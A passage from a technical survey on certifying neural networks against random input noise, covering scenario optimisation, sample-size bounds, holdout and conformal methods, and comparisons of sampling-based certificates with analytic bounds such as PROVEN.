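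A network's loss is not quadratic, so the method first uses a matrix inequality to prove that some quadratic function of the input overestimates it. The bound depends heavily on which quadratic is chosen. Kishida proves that the method coincides with the confidence ellipsoid when a particular ellipsoid describes the input, in which case the factor of n reappears in the bound. But the conditions are linear in N, β, the overestimating quadratic and the ReLU multipliers, so one semidefinite program could optimise all of them together. For a linear margin, this would recover 1/17 in any dimension. Kishida notes that in practice the input's quadratic is usually fixed in advance. The method still has the scaling problems of the ellipsoid method, and the control experiment uses a system with only two state variables.

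## Scenario optimisation from sampled inputs

Scenario optimisation uses only the network's outputs on randomly drawn inputs, not its weights. This removes the relaxation gap but introduces a risk δ that the certificate is wrong because of the sample drawn.

### Replacing a chance constraint with samples

A chance constraint requires a random condition to hold with at least a stated probability. For example, to make the strongest possible statement about the margin, an engineer would solve

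maximise t subject to P(g(X) ≥ t) ≥ 1 − ε.

The best t is the probabilistic robustness level, and the network meets the failure level ε exactly when this t is nonnegative. But checking the constraint for even one value of t is as hard as the original verification problem. The scenario program instead uses N independent draws X₁, …, X_N:

maximise t subject to g(Xⱼ) ≥ t for j = 1, …, N.

Each constraint now requires one run of the network. In general, a scenario program has d decision variables, collected in a vector θ, and each sample adds one constraint on θ. The standard theory requires the program to be convex in θ but places no condition on how the constraints depend on the samples. It suits neural networks because the constraint g(x) ≥ t is linear in t, however complicated g is as a function of x.

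The solution θ* satisfies all N sampled constraints, but it may still violate the constraint given by a new draw of X. The violation probability V(θ*) is the probability that this happens. It is random because θ* depends on the samples.

### The theorem for convex programs

A support constraint is one whose removal changes the solution. A convex program with d variables has at most d of them. With one variable, the tightest constraint alone determines the solution, and in a linear program with two variables, the optimum generally lies where two constraint lines cross. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) gives the example of the strip of smallest vertical width that contains N random points in the plane. The strip has three variables (slope, height and half-width), and three points determine it, so deleting any other point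 would leave it unchanged.

The number of support constraints limits how often a new sample can violate the solution. Suppose we draw one more sample and solve the program again with N + 1 constraints. If the new sample violates the old solution, it must be a support constraint of the larger program, because adding it changed the solution. At most d of the N + 1 samples are support constraints, and by symmetry the last one drawn is as likely to be one as any other. The average violation probability is therefore at most d/(N + 1).

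An average does not rule out an unlucky set of samples, so Campi and Garatti bound the whole distribution of V(θ*):

P(V(θ*) > ε) ≤ Σᵢ₌₀^(d−1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. To certify ε with sampling risk δ, we need N large enough to make this binomial tail at most δ.

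The theorem requires independent samples and a program that has a solution. If there are several optimal solutions, a fixed tie-breaking rule is enough. The bound is exact whenever the program has exactly d support constraints with probability 1, as in the strip example, so no smaller bound can hold for all convex programs. The bound is conservative for the smallest disc around N points, because two distant points can be enough to determine the disc.

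With 1,650 points, the strip contains at least 99% of the probability, with a sampling risk of about 10⁻⁵ that it does not. An earlier bound sums, over every group of d samples, the probability that the group's solution has a violation probability above ε and yet the remaining N − d samples all satisfy it. This gives C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d), which is 48.4 for the strip and so provides no guarantee, because it exceeds 1.

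### How many samples are enough

The binomial condition has no closed-form solution for N when d > 1, although a computer finds the answer immediately. Anderson and Sojoudi use a simpler sufficient size, which they take from Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d).

We can check it with a Chernoff bound. For εN ≥ d, the binomial tail is at most exp(−(εN − d)²/(2εN)). Setting εN = 2(ln(1/δ) + d) makes the exponent at most −ln(1/δ), so the tail is at most δ.

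In both conditions, N depends on δ only through a logarithm, so making δ small adds relatively few samples. N is inversely proportional to ε, so halving ε doubles the number of samples. N also grows with the number of variables d, and once d is much larger than ln(1/δ), the binomial condition requires roughly d/ε samples. Neither condition depends on the number of inputs, layers or neurons, although a larger network takes longer to run.

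The simple formula is easier to use than the binomial condition but requires more samples. For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives 4,303 samples, while Campi and Garatti calculate 2,942 from the binomial condition. The proportional excess is largest for programs with few variables, including both programs that Anderson and Sojoudi solve.

### The smallest sampled margin

The solution of the one-variable program is the smallest sampled margin,

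t̂ = min g(Xⱼ).

Anderson and Sojoudi use t̂ as their certificate. With enough samples, we can have confidence of at least 1 − δ that a random input's margin is at least t̂ with probability at least 1 − ε. A nonnegative t̂ therefore certifies that the failure probability is at most ε. A negative t̂ does not certify safety, but it still gives a level that the margin rarely falls below.

When d = 1, the binomial sum has a single term, (1 − ε)ᴺ, and t̂ is nonnegative exactly when no run has failed. The certificate is therefore the earlier zero-failure test, which requires N safe runs, and it has the same sampling risk. Optimisation also gives the level t̂ without further samples.

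For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, this test needs 11,508 samples, while the simple formula gives 25,026, more than twice as many. Completing 25,026 runs without a failure would support a smaller ε of 0.00046 at the same δ. But if the engineer needs only ε = 0.001, the extra runs just add chances to fail the test.

In the Gaussian version of the linear example, the failure probability p is 3.2 in 100,000. The network passes the test about 69% of the time with 11,508 samples and about 45% of the time with 25,026, regardless of the input dimension. When it passes the smaller test, the certified upper bound on the failure probability is about 30 times the true value. The smallest of 11,508 margins is typically about 0.15σ‖w‖, while the true probabilistic robustness level at ε = 0.001 is 0.91σ‖w‖.

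In general, a network has an even chance of passing only if p is about 0.69/N. For δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 17 times smaller than the ε that the test certifies, because the test must almost never pass a network with p > ε. (Tests that tolerate some failures reduce this factor, as discussed below under the cost of sampling.)

Anderson and Sojoudi's check shows the same effect. For one digit image, they took the radii certified at various levels and estimated the failure rate at each radius with more than 48,000 new noise vectors. At the radii certified for ε = 0.25, the five ReLU networks failed 0.1% to 0.3% of the time. The formula requires 101 samples for this level, and 101 samples are unlikely to all pass unless p is below about 1%.

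For a classifier, they test one rival class at a time, chosen at random in the experiments. The same runs can certify the whole classification if we define the margin as the true class's score minus the highest rival score. This margin is still a single number per run, so d remains 1 and we don't have to divide ε by nine, as we did when combining separate certificates. This change is harder for the analytic methods, because taking the highest rival score adds another nonlinearity to relax.

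### Searching for the largest radius

Anderson and Sojoudi also use the test to find how much noise a classifier tolerates. They draw noise uniformly from a box of radius r and use bisection to find the largest r at which the classifier passes, as in PROVEN but with new samples at every step. On a laptop, the search for a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons took about nine minutes at ε = 0.001 and 1.5 seconds at ε = 0.25. The next section compares the radii with PROVEN's.

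The stated guarantee applies the sampling risk δ only to the final radius, but the search tests a radius at every step, and an unsafe one can pass by chance each time. Over s steps, the probability of at least one false pass can be almost sδ. Drawing new samples at each step does not remove this problem, but it allows a simple correction, running each test at δ/s. With 20 steps, ε = 0.001 and an overall δ of 10⁻⁵, the zero-failure test then needs 14,502 samples per step instead of 11,508. Alternatively, one can treat the search as exploratory and run a single new test at the chosen radius, accepting that it may fail.

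This objection nevertheless does not affect the published radii if each step used the number of samples that the theorem requires. For d = 1, the simple formula gives so many more samples than necessary that the true risk of one test is at most δ²/e², where e is the base of natural logarithms. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the total risk could reach δ only after more than 700,000 steps. Someone who used the exact sample size instead to save time would lose this protection and would have to divide δ among the steps.

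A successful search also certifies only the noise distributions it tested. Passing at radius r does not prove that uniform noise of a smaller radius is equally safe, because unsafe inputs could be concentrated near the nominal image. "Largest" therefore describes the result of the search and is not part of the guarantee.

### Fitting a set for safety and for size

The smallest margin shows how close the outputs come to the boundary of the safe set but not where else they lie. In their second paper, Anderson and Sojoudi use one program to both certify and localise the outputs by fitting a set to the sampled ones. They choose a family of sets, such as balls of any centre and radius, and require the fitted set to contain all N sampled outputs. The scenario theorem then guarantees, with sampling risk δ, that this set contains a new output with probability at least 1 − ε.

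For any output set with this coverage, the smallest value of a·y + b over the set is a valid lower bound on the probabilistic robustness level. The argument is the same as for the confidence ellipsoid, except that the set now lies in the output space, so no proof about the network is necessary. For a ball with centre c and radius R, the smallest value is a·c + b − R‖a‖. They solve

maximise a·c + b − R‖a‖ − λR² subject to ‖f(Xⱼ) − c‖ ≤ R for every j.

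The number λ ≥ 0 determines how strongly the program penalises size. The program is convex and has n_y + 1 variables for a network with n_y outputs. Anderson and Sojoudi also give general conditions under which other families of sets lead to convex programs.

Since the set contains every sampled output, its safety level cannot exceed the smallest sampled margin. With λ = 0, the two are equal because a sufficiently large ball can touch the least safe output and still contain all the others. Infinitely many balls achieve this if a single output has the smallest margin, so the solution without a size penalty can be huge. The second method therefore cannot certify a half-space that the first method would reject on the same samples, but unlike the first, it also localises the outputs.

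Their main example is a network with five inputs, hidden layers of 35 and 30 ReLUs, two outputs and random weights. Each input is uniformly distributed within 0.1 of 1. The set is an ellipse with a fixed shape, so the program has three variables, two for the centre and one for the size. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the simple formula gives 291 samples, although 159 are enough to satisfy the binomial condition. The safety level is 42.72 without a size penalty, 42.71 with λ = 0.0001 and 42.48 with λ = 1. The strongest penalty lowers the safety level by less than 1%, but shrinks the ellipse from one that gives almost no information about the outputs to one that fits them closely. Each program took about 15 seconds to solve.

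A smaller example shows why it can be a mistake to fit the tightest set first and check safety afterwards. The network applies a ReLU to each of two inputs, which are uniform on a diamond with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ReLU moves the lower half of the diamond up to the horizontal axis, so the outputs fill the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). An output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5, so every output is safe.

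The smallest disc that covers this triangle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1. It extends down to −1, well into the unsafe region, although the network never produces an output there. Raising the centre and enlarging the disc to keep the two lower corners inside flattens its bottom. A disc of radius 1.25 centred at (1, 0.75) extends down only to −0.5, which is enough to certify the network. With λ = 0.1, the optimal disc for the full triangle has a radius of about 1.55 and extends down to −0.37. In Anderson and Sojoudi's sampled version, the joint program also certifies the network, while the smallest covering disc does not.

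The simple test would have sufficed here. About half of the outputs lie on the horizontal axis and none lies below it, so the smallest sampled margin is almost certainly 0.5. The failure comes from using a disc to describe a triangle, and it matters only when the goal is to describe the set of outputs.

### An ellipse shaped by its own samples

The derivation of the certificate for the 5-35-30-2 network is flawed. Anderson and Sojoudi set the shape of the ellipse from the covariance matrix of the same 291 outputs that the ellipse must contain. The scenario theorem applies only if the family of sets is fixed before the samples are drawn and the program chooses only the three counted variables.

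When the ellipse's shape is fixed, at most three outputs determine the ellipse, and the other 288 serve as independent checks on it. If the shape is instead estimated from all the outputs, deleting any one of them slightly changes the covariance matrix and therefore the ellipse. Every output can then be a support constraint, so the bound of three no longer holds.

The practical error is probably small. A two-dimensional covariance matrix has only three distinct entries, which can be estimated reasonably well from 291 points, and the sample size was nearly twice what three variables require. Still, the theorem does not prove the stated guarantee for this procedure.

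One repair is to estimate the shape from a separate batch of outputs, hold it fixed, and then draw new outputs for the scenario program. The first batch can be any size, since a badly estimated shape makes the ellipse larger but does not invalidate the certificate.

Another option is to optimise the shape in the program too and count the extra variables. In two dimensions, a free ellipse has five variables instead of three, and the binomial condition then requires about 200 samples, so 291 would still be enough. However, while minimising the volume of a free ellipse is a convex problem, the safety level is not a concave function of the same variables. The engineer would therefore have to fit the smallest ellipse first and then read off its safety level, which reintroduces the weakness of the two-step approach.

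### Free ellipsoids and the number of outputs

Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, had already fitted ellipsoids without fixing their shape in advance. They estimate the reachable set of a control system, which is the set of all states the system can be in at a given time. They simulate the system with random initial states and disturbances, then find the smallest-volume set of the form ‖Ay − b‖ ≤ 1 that contains the simulated states by minimising −log det A, as in the semidefinite program of Fazlyab and colleagues. A network can take the place of the control system, with its output as the final state.

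The symmetric matrix A has n_y(n_y + 1)/2 free entries and b has n_y, so

d = n_y(n_y + 3)/2.

The dimension d is 5 for two outputs, 65 for ten and 501,500 for a thousand. Restricting A to be diagonal reduces d to 2n_y, but the ellipsoid's axes must then be parallel to the coordinate axes. If the norm is also the largest absolute coordinate, the set is a box that extends from the smallest to the largest sampled value of each output, so the program needs no solver.

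The table shows the sample sizes for a network with ten outputs at ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| What the program fits | Variables | Binomial condition | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | 1 | 1,146 | 2,503 |
| Ball | 11 | about 3,110 | 4,503 |
| Box or axis-parallel ellipsoid | 20 | about 4,490 | 6,303 |
| Full ellipsoid | 65 | about 10,500 | 15,303 |

Fitting a full ellipsoid is practical for ten classes, but for a thousand classes it would take about 50 million runs. The one-variable test would still take 1,146, so there is little reason to fit an ellipsoid if the only question is whether the output is safe.

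Devonport and Arcak test their method on a model of a powered leg brace that helps its wearer stand up. The model has six states and 12 uncertain parameters, which depend on body weight. They choose ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, and replace the factor 2 in the formula above with e/(e − 1) (about 1.58), which slightly improves it. They then need 1,510 simulations for a full ellipsoid with 27 variables, and 1,036 for an axis-parallel one with 12. The exact binomial sample size for the full ellipsoid is about 1,390.

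They then estimate the coverage from 46,052 further simulations. At all three times they examine, both kinds of ellipsoid contain more than 99.2% of the new states, compared with the guaranteed 95%. The difference is partly due to the very small δ. By the symmetry argument, the average share of states outside the full ellipsoid is at most 27/1,511, or 1.8%, and most of the gap between 1.8% and 5% is protection against an unlucky sample. Simulation takes most of the time, with over an hour for the 1,510 runs and 24 seconds for the optimisation. A neural network runs much faster than this simulation, so the division of time could be different.

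### Discarding samples

The smallest set that contains every sampled output depends on the most extreme ones, and a single outlier can make it much larger. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, therefore allow the engineer to delete k of the N constraints after seeing the samples, in order to improve the solution. The guarantee then holds with sampling risk δ if

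C(k + d − 1, k) · Σᵢ₌₀^(k+d−1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ.

The sum has k more terms than in the original condition because the final solution violates the k deleted constraints. The factor in front of the sum accounts for the freedom to choose which constraints to delete.

For a disc in the plane, with d = 3, N = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the condition allows up to 48 discarded outputs. A disc that excludes 4.8% of the sample can therefore be guaranteed to exclude at most 10% of future outputs. An explicit formula for k, which avoids solving the condition numerically, allows only 33. Without discarding, the same 1,000 outputs give a lower ε, about 1.7%, but for a larger disc. Discarding is useful when the engineer has more samples than the required ε needs and wants a tighter set.

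With one variable, the leading factor equals 1 because the only useful choice is to delete the k smallest margins. The certificate is then the (k + 1)-th smallest margin, and the condition becomes the binomial test with k allowed failures.

The one-variable case also connects scenario optimisation with split conformal prediction, a statistical method for building prediction sets. It starts from a fixed set and a score that measures how far an output lies outside that set, and enlarges or shrinks the set until all but k of the outputs in a calibration sample lie inside. This is the one-variable scenario program with k discarded samples, so both methods give the same set and the same binomial tail.

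Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, study this relationship and correct an error in an earlier paper. The conformal guarantee requires k to be fixed in advance, but the earlier paper counted how many outputs fell outside an existing set and used that count as k. They fix this by dividing δ among all K + 1 possible values of k, where K is the size of the calibration sample, just as the radius search must divide δ among its steps. For 1,000 samples with no violations and δ = 10⁻⁵, the correction raises the certified level from 1.1% to 1.8%.

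The same paper includes a closed formula intended to match the levels of the scenario and conformal methods, but the formula cannot be right as printed. For 1,000 samples and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε of about 0.004%. A set that excludes twice that share of outputs would still contain all 1,000 sampled outputs more than 90% of the time, so no procedure could certify that level from these samples.

### Nonconvex sets and separate test samples

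A neural network's outputs may form a curved or disconnected region that no ellipsoid describes well. Better-fitting sets usually lead to nonconvex programs, for which the number of support constraints can exceed d. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended scenario theory to nonconvex problems and to decisions that do not come from optimisation. They solve the problem first, then count the samples the solution depended on and compute ε from that count.

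A simple version of the argument goes back to groups of samples. Suppose that some s of the N samples, on their own, would have produced the same solution. The other N − s samples then serve as checks. There are C(N, s) possible groups of that size, and s could be anything from 0 to N − 1, so dividing δ equally among these N cases gives

ε = 1 − [δ / (N · C(N, s))]^(1/(N−s)).

For N = 3,000, s = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁹, ε is 3.1%. If the solution depends on all N samples, as with the ellipse shaped by its own covariance matrix, no samples are left to test it and ε is 1. In a nonconvex problem, deleting several samples together may change the solution even if deleting any one of them does not, so one has to confirm that the remaining samples reproduce it.

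Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024) apply this approach to reachable sets in *Nonconvex scenario optimization for data-driven reachability*. In one of their set families, each set contains the points where a sum of bell-shaped functions exceeds a threshold. Identifying the support samples requires re-solving the program with each sample removed in turn, which is slow for thousands of samples.

A year later, two of them and their colleagues recommended a simpler procedure, the holdout method, which uses one part of the sample to determine the set and a separate part to test it. Because the set is fixed before the test samples are drawn, the bound does not depend on how many variables the set has or whether the program is convex. If k of the M test outputs fall outside the set, ε is the largest violation probability at which k or fewer violations would still occur with probability at least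 δ. For k = 0, this is the zero-failure test again.

In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) compare the two procedures with 3,000 samples and δ = 10⁻⁹ on a two-state oscillator and a six-state quadrotor model. The table gives the best split they found for the holdout method.

| System | Samples for fitting and testing | ε, holdout | Time, holdout | ε, counting support samples | Time, counting support samples |
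|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 1,500 and 1,500 | 1.8% | 10–15 seconds | 3.5% | 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor | 1,000 and 2,000 | 1.9% | 35–50 seconds | 5.1% | 5.5 hours |

The holdout method certified a level about half as high in a small fraction of the time, with sets of about the same size. A bad split can make ε much larger. With only 10 test samples, ε is 87% even if none of them falls outside the set, and with 10 samples for fitting, the set was so small that ε was about 77%. Strictly, someone who tries nine splits and reports the best should divide δ by nine, but at δ = 10⁻⁹ this would raise ε by only about a tenth.

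The 2025 paper also considers whether enlarging a fitted set slightly could turn the probabilistic guarantee into a certain one. This would require a bound on how fast the output can change between sampled inputs, and samples close enough together for that bound to be useful. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the input dimension, which rules out using this for image classifiers.

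When the network is fixed and the safe set is given, nothing is fitted to the samples, so every sample is a test sample. Anderson and Sojoudi's first method is then the holdout method with no violations. Scenario optimisation is useful mainly when one also wants to choose a set that describes the outputs.

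## How loose the bounds are, and where the looseness arises

Anderson and Sojoudi conclude from their experiments that researchers should certify networks against random noise by sampling instead of adapting worst-case techniques, whose bounds they consider too loose for nonlinear networks. In their results, the noise radii certified by the two approaches differ by up to a factor of 64 at ε = 0.001, and by more at higher failure levels. But an analytic bound can be loose for several reasons, some much easier to remove than others.

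### Relaxation, tail bound and region

PROVEN's certificate for bounded noise rests on two inequalities:

p ≤ P(g_L(X) < 0) ≤ exp(−μ_L² / (2r²‖A‖²)).

The relaxation gap is the difference between the failure probability p and the probability that the lower linear function is negative. The tail-bound gap is the difference between that second probability and Hoeffding's bound on it. For example, the earlier network with 25 inputs and one hidden neuron fails about 0.05% of the time. Fast-Lin's lower function is negative 0.18% of the time, and Hoeffding's bound on that probability is 25%. CROWN's lower function has no relaxation gap on this network, but Hoeffding's bound is still 17%.

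A confidence ellipsoid adds a gap that depends on the shape of the region. Let E* be the largest ellipsoid of the chosen shape that the network really maps into the safe set, and let Ê be the largest one that the semidefinite program can prove safe, with squared radius ρ̂². Then

p ≤ P(X ∉ E*) ≤ P(X ∉ Ê) ≤ n/ρ̂².

The first inequality is loose because the certificate counts every input outside E* as a failure, although most may be safe. The second is loose because of the relaxation. The third is Chebyshev's inequality, which is necessary only when the input distribution is unknown.

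In the dual methods, the gap is E[h(X)] − p, where h is the dominating function. Restricting h to a simple form, such as a line or a quadratic, loosens the bound, as a weak tail bound does. Maximising over each layer separately adds a relaxation gap.

A sampled bound has none of these gaps, but it has to allow for an unlucky sample.

### The linear example

The table lists the failure level each method certifies for the linear margin with 784 inputs and a nominal value of 4σ‖w‖. "None" means the method gives no bound below 1.

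| Method | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Cause of the looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure probability | 0.0032% | 0.0031% | |
| Exact distribution of the linear function | 0.0032% | 0.0031% | No looseness |
| Ellipsoid stretched in every direction except w | 0.006% | 0.006% | Region |
| Chernoff bound for the known distribution | 0.034% | 0.033% | Tail bound |
| Lipschitz concentration, mean margin known | 0.034% | 1.5% | Tail bound |
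| 11,508 runs without a failure, δ = 0.00001 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Sampling |
| One-sided Chebyshev bound on the margin | 5.9% | 5.9% | Tail bound |
| Hoeffding's inequality | Not applicable | 6.9% | Tail bound |
| Line through mean and range | None | 92% | Tail bound |
| Chi-squared ellipsoid | Almost 100% | Not applicable | Region |
| Chebyshev ellipsoid | None | None | Region and tail bound |
| Worst-case proof | None | None | Region |

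A linear margin has no relaxation gap, so all the variation in the results comes from the other causes. The choice of region matters most, since Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of about 6% when applied to the margin but no bound when applied to the 784-dimensional input. The choice of tail bound matters less, and the Chernoff bound removes most of the looseness from this cause whenever the noise distribution is known.

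A network with hidden layers also has a relaxation gap, and its size is an empirical question.

### PROVEN and sampling on digit classifiers

Anderson and Sojoudi ran PROVEN and their own sampling method on the same fully connected MNIST classifiers. They used uniform noise and searched for the largest radius each method could certify. They averaged the radii over ten images, with one randomly chosen rival class for each, and set the sampling risk δ to 0.00001. The table shows the results for the ReLU networks at ε = 0.001.

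| Hidden layers | Worst-case radius | PROVEN | Sampling | Ratio | Time, PROVEN | Time, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.350 | 7 | 0.04 s | 77 s |
| 3 of 20 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.351 | 9 | 0.09 s | 61 s |
| 2 of 1,024 | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.607 | 11 | 0.9 s | 214 s |
| 3 of 1,024 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.645 | 18 | 22 s | 363 s |
| 4 of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.569 | 44 | 67 s | 535 s |

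With other activations, the ratio for four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons is 18 for sigmoid, 50 for arctan and 64 for tanh. Sampling is slower than PROVEN at this failure level, but its running time falls as ε rises, while PROVEN's hardly changes. At ε = 0.25, sampling takes 1.5 seconds on the largest ReLU network and PROVEN takes 55 seconds.

The sampled radii for the three wide ReLU networks lie between 0.57 and 0.65, so the networks tolerate similar amounts of noise. PROVEN's radius, however, falls by a factor of more than four from two hidden layers to four. The decline therefore comes from the analytic bound.

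Practically all of the factor of 44 comes from the relaxation in the analytic bound. On the four-layer network, PROVEN's radius is 0.01289 at ε = 0.001 and 0.01293 at ε = 0.5. Weng and colleagues report 0.01295 for the same architecture at ε = 0.95, where μ_L is almost zero, so this radius is close to the limit for any tail bound. Even an exact calculation of the tail probability would therefore extend the radius at ε = 0.001 by less than 1%.

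For the smallest network, with two layers of 20 neurons, an exact tail calculation could add about 10%, which is still minor compared with a factor of seven.

Part of this relaxation gap also comes from the region, because PROVEN computes each neuron's range over the whole box, including corners that the noise almost never reaches.

### Linear classifiers, where the relaxation is exact

Anderson and Sojoudi repeated the comparison on linear classifiers with random weights, for which PROVEN's linear bounds are exact. They ran the sampling method 30 times on each classifier and averaged the radii. The next table gives the results at ε = 0.001. Its last column shows PROVEN's radius multiplied by √3, the effect of replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the closed-form bound for uniform noise described earlier.

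| Inputs | PROVEN, Hoeffding | Sampling | Closed-form bound for uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.224 | 0.374 | 0.389 |
| 100 | 0.272 | 0.434 | 0.471 |
| 500 | 0.352 | 0.552 | 0.609 |
| 1,000 | 0.093 | 0.148 | 0.161 |

The sampled radius is still about 1.6 times PROVEN's, which matches the ratio calculated for a linear margin. If the margin has nominal value m, Hoeffding's inequality certifies a radius of m/(3.72‖w‖) at ε = 0.001. The sum of many uniform terms is nearly Gaussian, so the true radius is about m/(1.78‖w‖), or 2.1 times as large. The sampling method uses 25,026 runs and has an even chance of passing when p is about 2.8 in 100,000, which corresponds to a radius of m/(2.33‖w‖), or 1.6 times Hoeffding's.

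Anderson and Sojoudi's method outperforms PROVEN in every linear configuration, but the last column shows that this advantage depends on Hoeffding's inequality. With a tail bound suited to uniform noise, the analytic radius is 4% to 10% larger than the average sampled one and has no sampling risk. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer sampling for linear models when the noise distribution is known.

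Both methods certify radii much smaller than the true one when ε is large. At ε = 0.25 with 50 inputs, PROVEN certifies a radius of 0.501 and sampling certifies 0.607, while the true radius is about 2.1 according to the Gaussian approximation. The sampled radius also varies more from run to run at this ε, with a standard deviation of 13% of its mean, compared with 4% at ε = 0.001.

### How loose the sampled bound is

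The table gives the full results of Anderson and Sojoudi's check, described earlier, of how often the five ReLU networks failed at the certified radii on one image. It also gives the number of runs that the sample-size formula requires.

| Certified ε | Runs required | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25,026 | 0 to 0.006% |
| 1% | 2,503 | 0 to 0.012% |
| 10% | 251 | 0.08% to 0.64% |
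| 25% | 101 | 0.10% to 0.31% |

The certified level of ε = 25% is at least 80 times the measured rate. The sample-size formula causes a small part of this difference, because 101 runs without a failure are enough to support ε = 10.8% at the same δ. The rest comes from requiring δ, the risk of a misleading sample, to be small.

Chance also affects the outcome. For the network with three layers of 20 neurons, the measured failure rate was 0.64% at the radius for ε = 10% but 0.19% at the radius for ε = 25%, although a higher permitted failure level should lead to a noisier input.

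The measured failure rates also allow a rough comparison of both methods with the true radius. The four-layer network failed 0.096% of the time at the radius certified for ε = 25%, so that radius is close to the true one for a failure probability of 0.1%. It averaged 0.83 over the ten images. For ε = 0.1%, sampling certified 0.57, about 70% of the true radius, and PROVEN certified less than 2% of it. The comparison is approximate because the failure rate comes from a single image. It suggests that a sampled bound that overstates the failure probability many times over may reduce the certified radius by only about a third, because the failure probability rises steeply with noise.

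### Limits of this comparison

The two radii carry different guarantees. The sampled certificate can be false with probability δ, but δ is so small here that avoiding that risk is hardly a reason to accept a radius 44 times smaller. More importantly, the sampled radius applies only to the uniform noise used in the test, while PROVEN's certificate covers every independent, zero-mean noise distribution inside the box. This extra coverage explains part of the tail-bound gap, but not the relaxation gap, which dominates on the deep networks.

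It is also unclear how much the largest radii matter in practice. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so uniform noise of radius 0.57 pushes a black pixel below 0 half of the time. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so a large share of the noisy pixels have values that no image file contains. A practical sensor model would use less noise or clip the result. The largest sampled radii therefore show that the classifiers are robust to this mathematical noise model. Even so, PROVEN's radii of 0.013 to 0.055 are too small to cover moderate noise.

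The networks are small by current standards, and PROVEN used linear bounds from 2018. These bounds have since improved considerably, for example in SDP-CROWN, although its published results are for worst-case noise in a ball.

Other work addresses the problem of the improbable corners by using probability to narrow the neurons' ranges. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) applies CROWN to a neural network that tests whether a statistical risk model fits its data, in order to prove a lower bound on the test's power, the probability that it detects a misfit of a given size. The input contains Gaussian noise, so each linear bound on a neuron is Gaussian too. The basic version of the method allows each bound to deviate from its mean by up to 4.47 standard deviations, instead of taking its worst value over a box. The network has 3,200 units that need such a range, and the probability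 that any of them leaves its range is at most 2.5%. The method allows another 2.5% for the tail of the final linear function, so the proven power is at least 95%. A sharper version counts the failure probability only for the ranges that the final bound uses.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) takes the ranges from sampled inputs instead. Sampled ranges are narrower than the true ones, so the method has to account for the underestimate. Its guarantee is probabilistic and combines an analytic relaxation with a sampling risk.

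No published result shows how much of the factor of 44 either approach removes on Anderson and Sojoudi's networks. Switching from Fast-Lin to CROWN enlarged PROVEN's radius on the four-layer network by a factor of only 1.6, so a large gap remains.

### Later comparisons on the same networks

Wang and Tsiotras compare the semidefinite method of Fazlyab and colleagues, their own implementation of PROVEN, and verifiers that split the problem into pieces. In every test, they check whether the output is safe with probability at least 95% under Gaussian noise, so ε = 0.05.

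The first comparison uses random networks small enough for every method to finish. Some have five inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, and the others are small convolutional networks with 16 inputs. According to a sampling tool accurate to 0.1 percentage points, 49 of the 60 networks meet the requirement. The splitting methods certify all 49, PROVEN certifies nine, and the semidefinite method certifies none.

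PROVEN's failures here must come almost entirely from the relaxation, since its formula for Gaussian noise uses no tail inequality. The semidefinite method also loses tightness because it bounds the output over a confidence region. A ball containing 95% of the noise has a radius of 3.3 standard deviations with five inputs and 5.1 with 16, but a margin that is linear in the noise stays positive with 95% probability if its mean is only 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Even an exact proof over the ball would therefore require two to three times the necessary margin. The results do not separate the loss caused by the region from the loss caused by the relaxation.

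The semidefinite method ran out of memory every time on trained image classifiers, so its looseness on these networks remains unmeasured. The table shows how often the other methods determined within two minutes whether the network meets the requirement. For splitting on neurons, the table gives the better of two strategies.

| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | Splitting the input space | Splitting on neurons |
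|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers, 16 channels | 3,072 | 87% | 27% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 benchmark | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |

PROVEN succeeds less often on deeper networks, as in the earlier experiments, but it takes at most 0.2 seconds on average. It comes close to the best method on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, so linear bounds can be tight enough to be useful on a large network.

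But the noise in these tests is extremely small. For the MNIST networks, 99.7% of the noise vectors have length below 0.02, so the standard deviation per pixel is about 0.0007, or a sixth of a grey level if pixels range from 0 to 1. The experiment therefore shows which analytic method is tighter, but not that any of these methods can certify a network under realistic noise.

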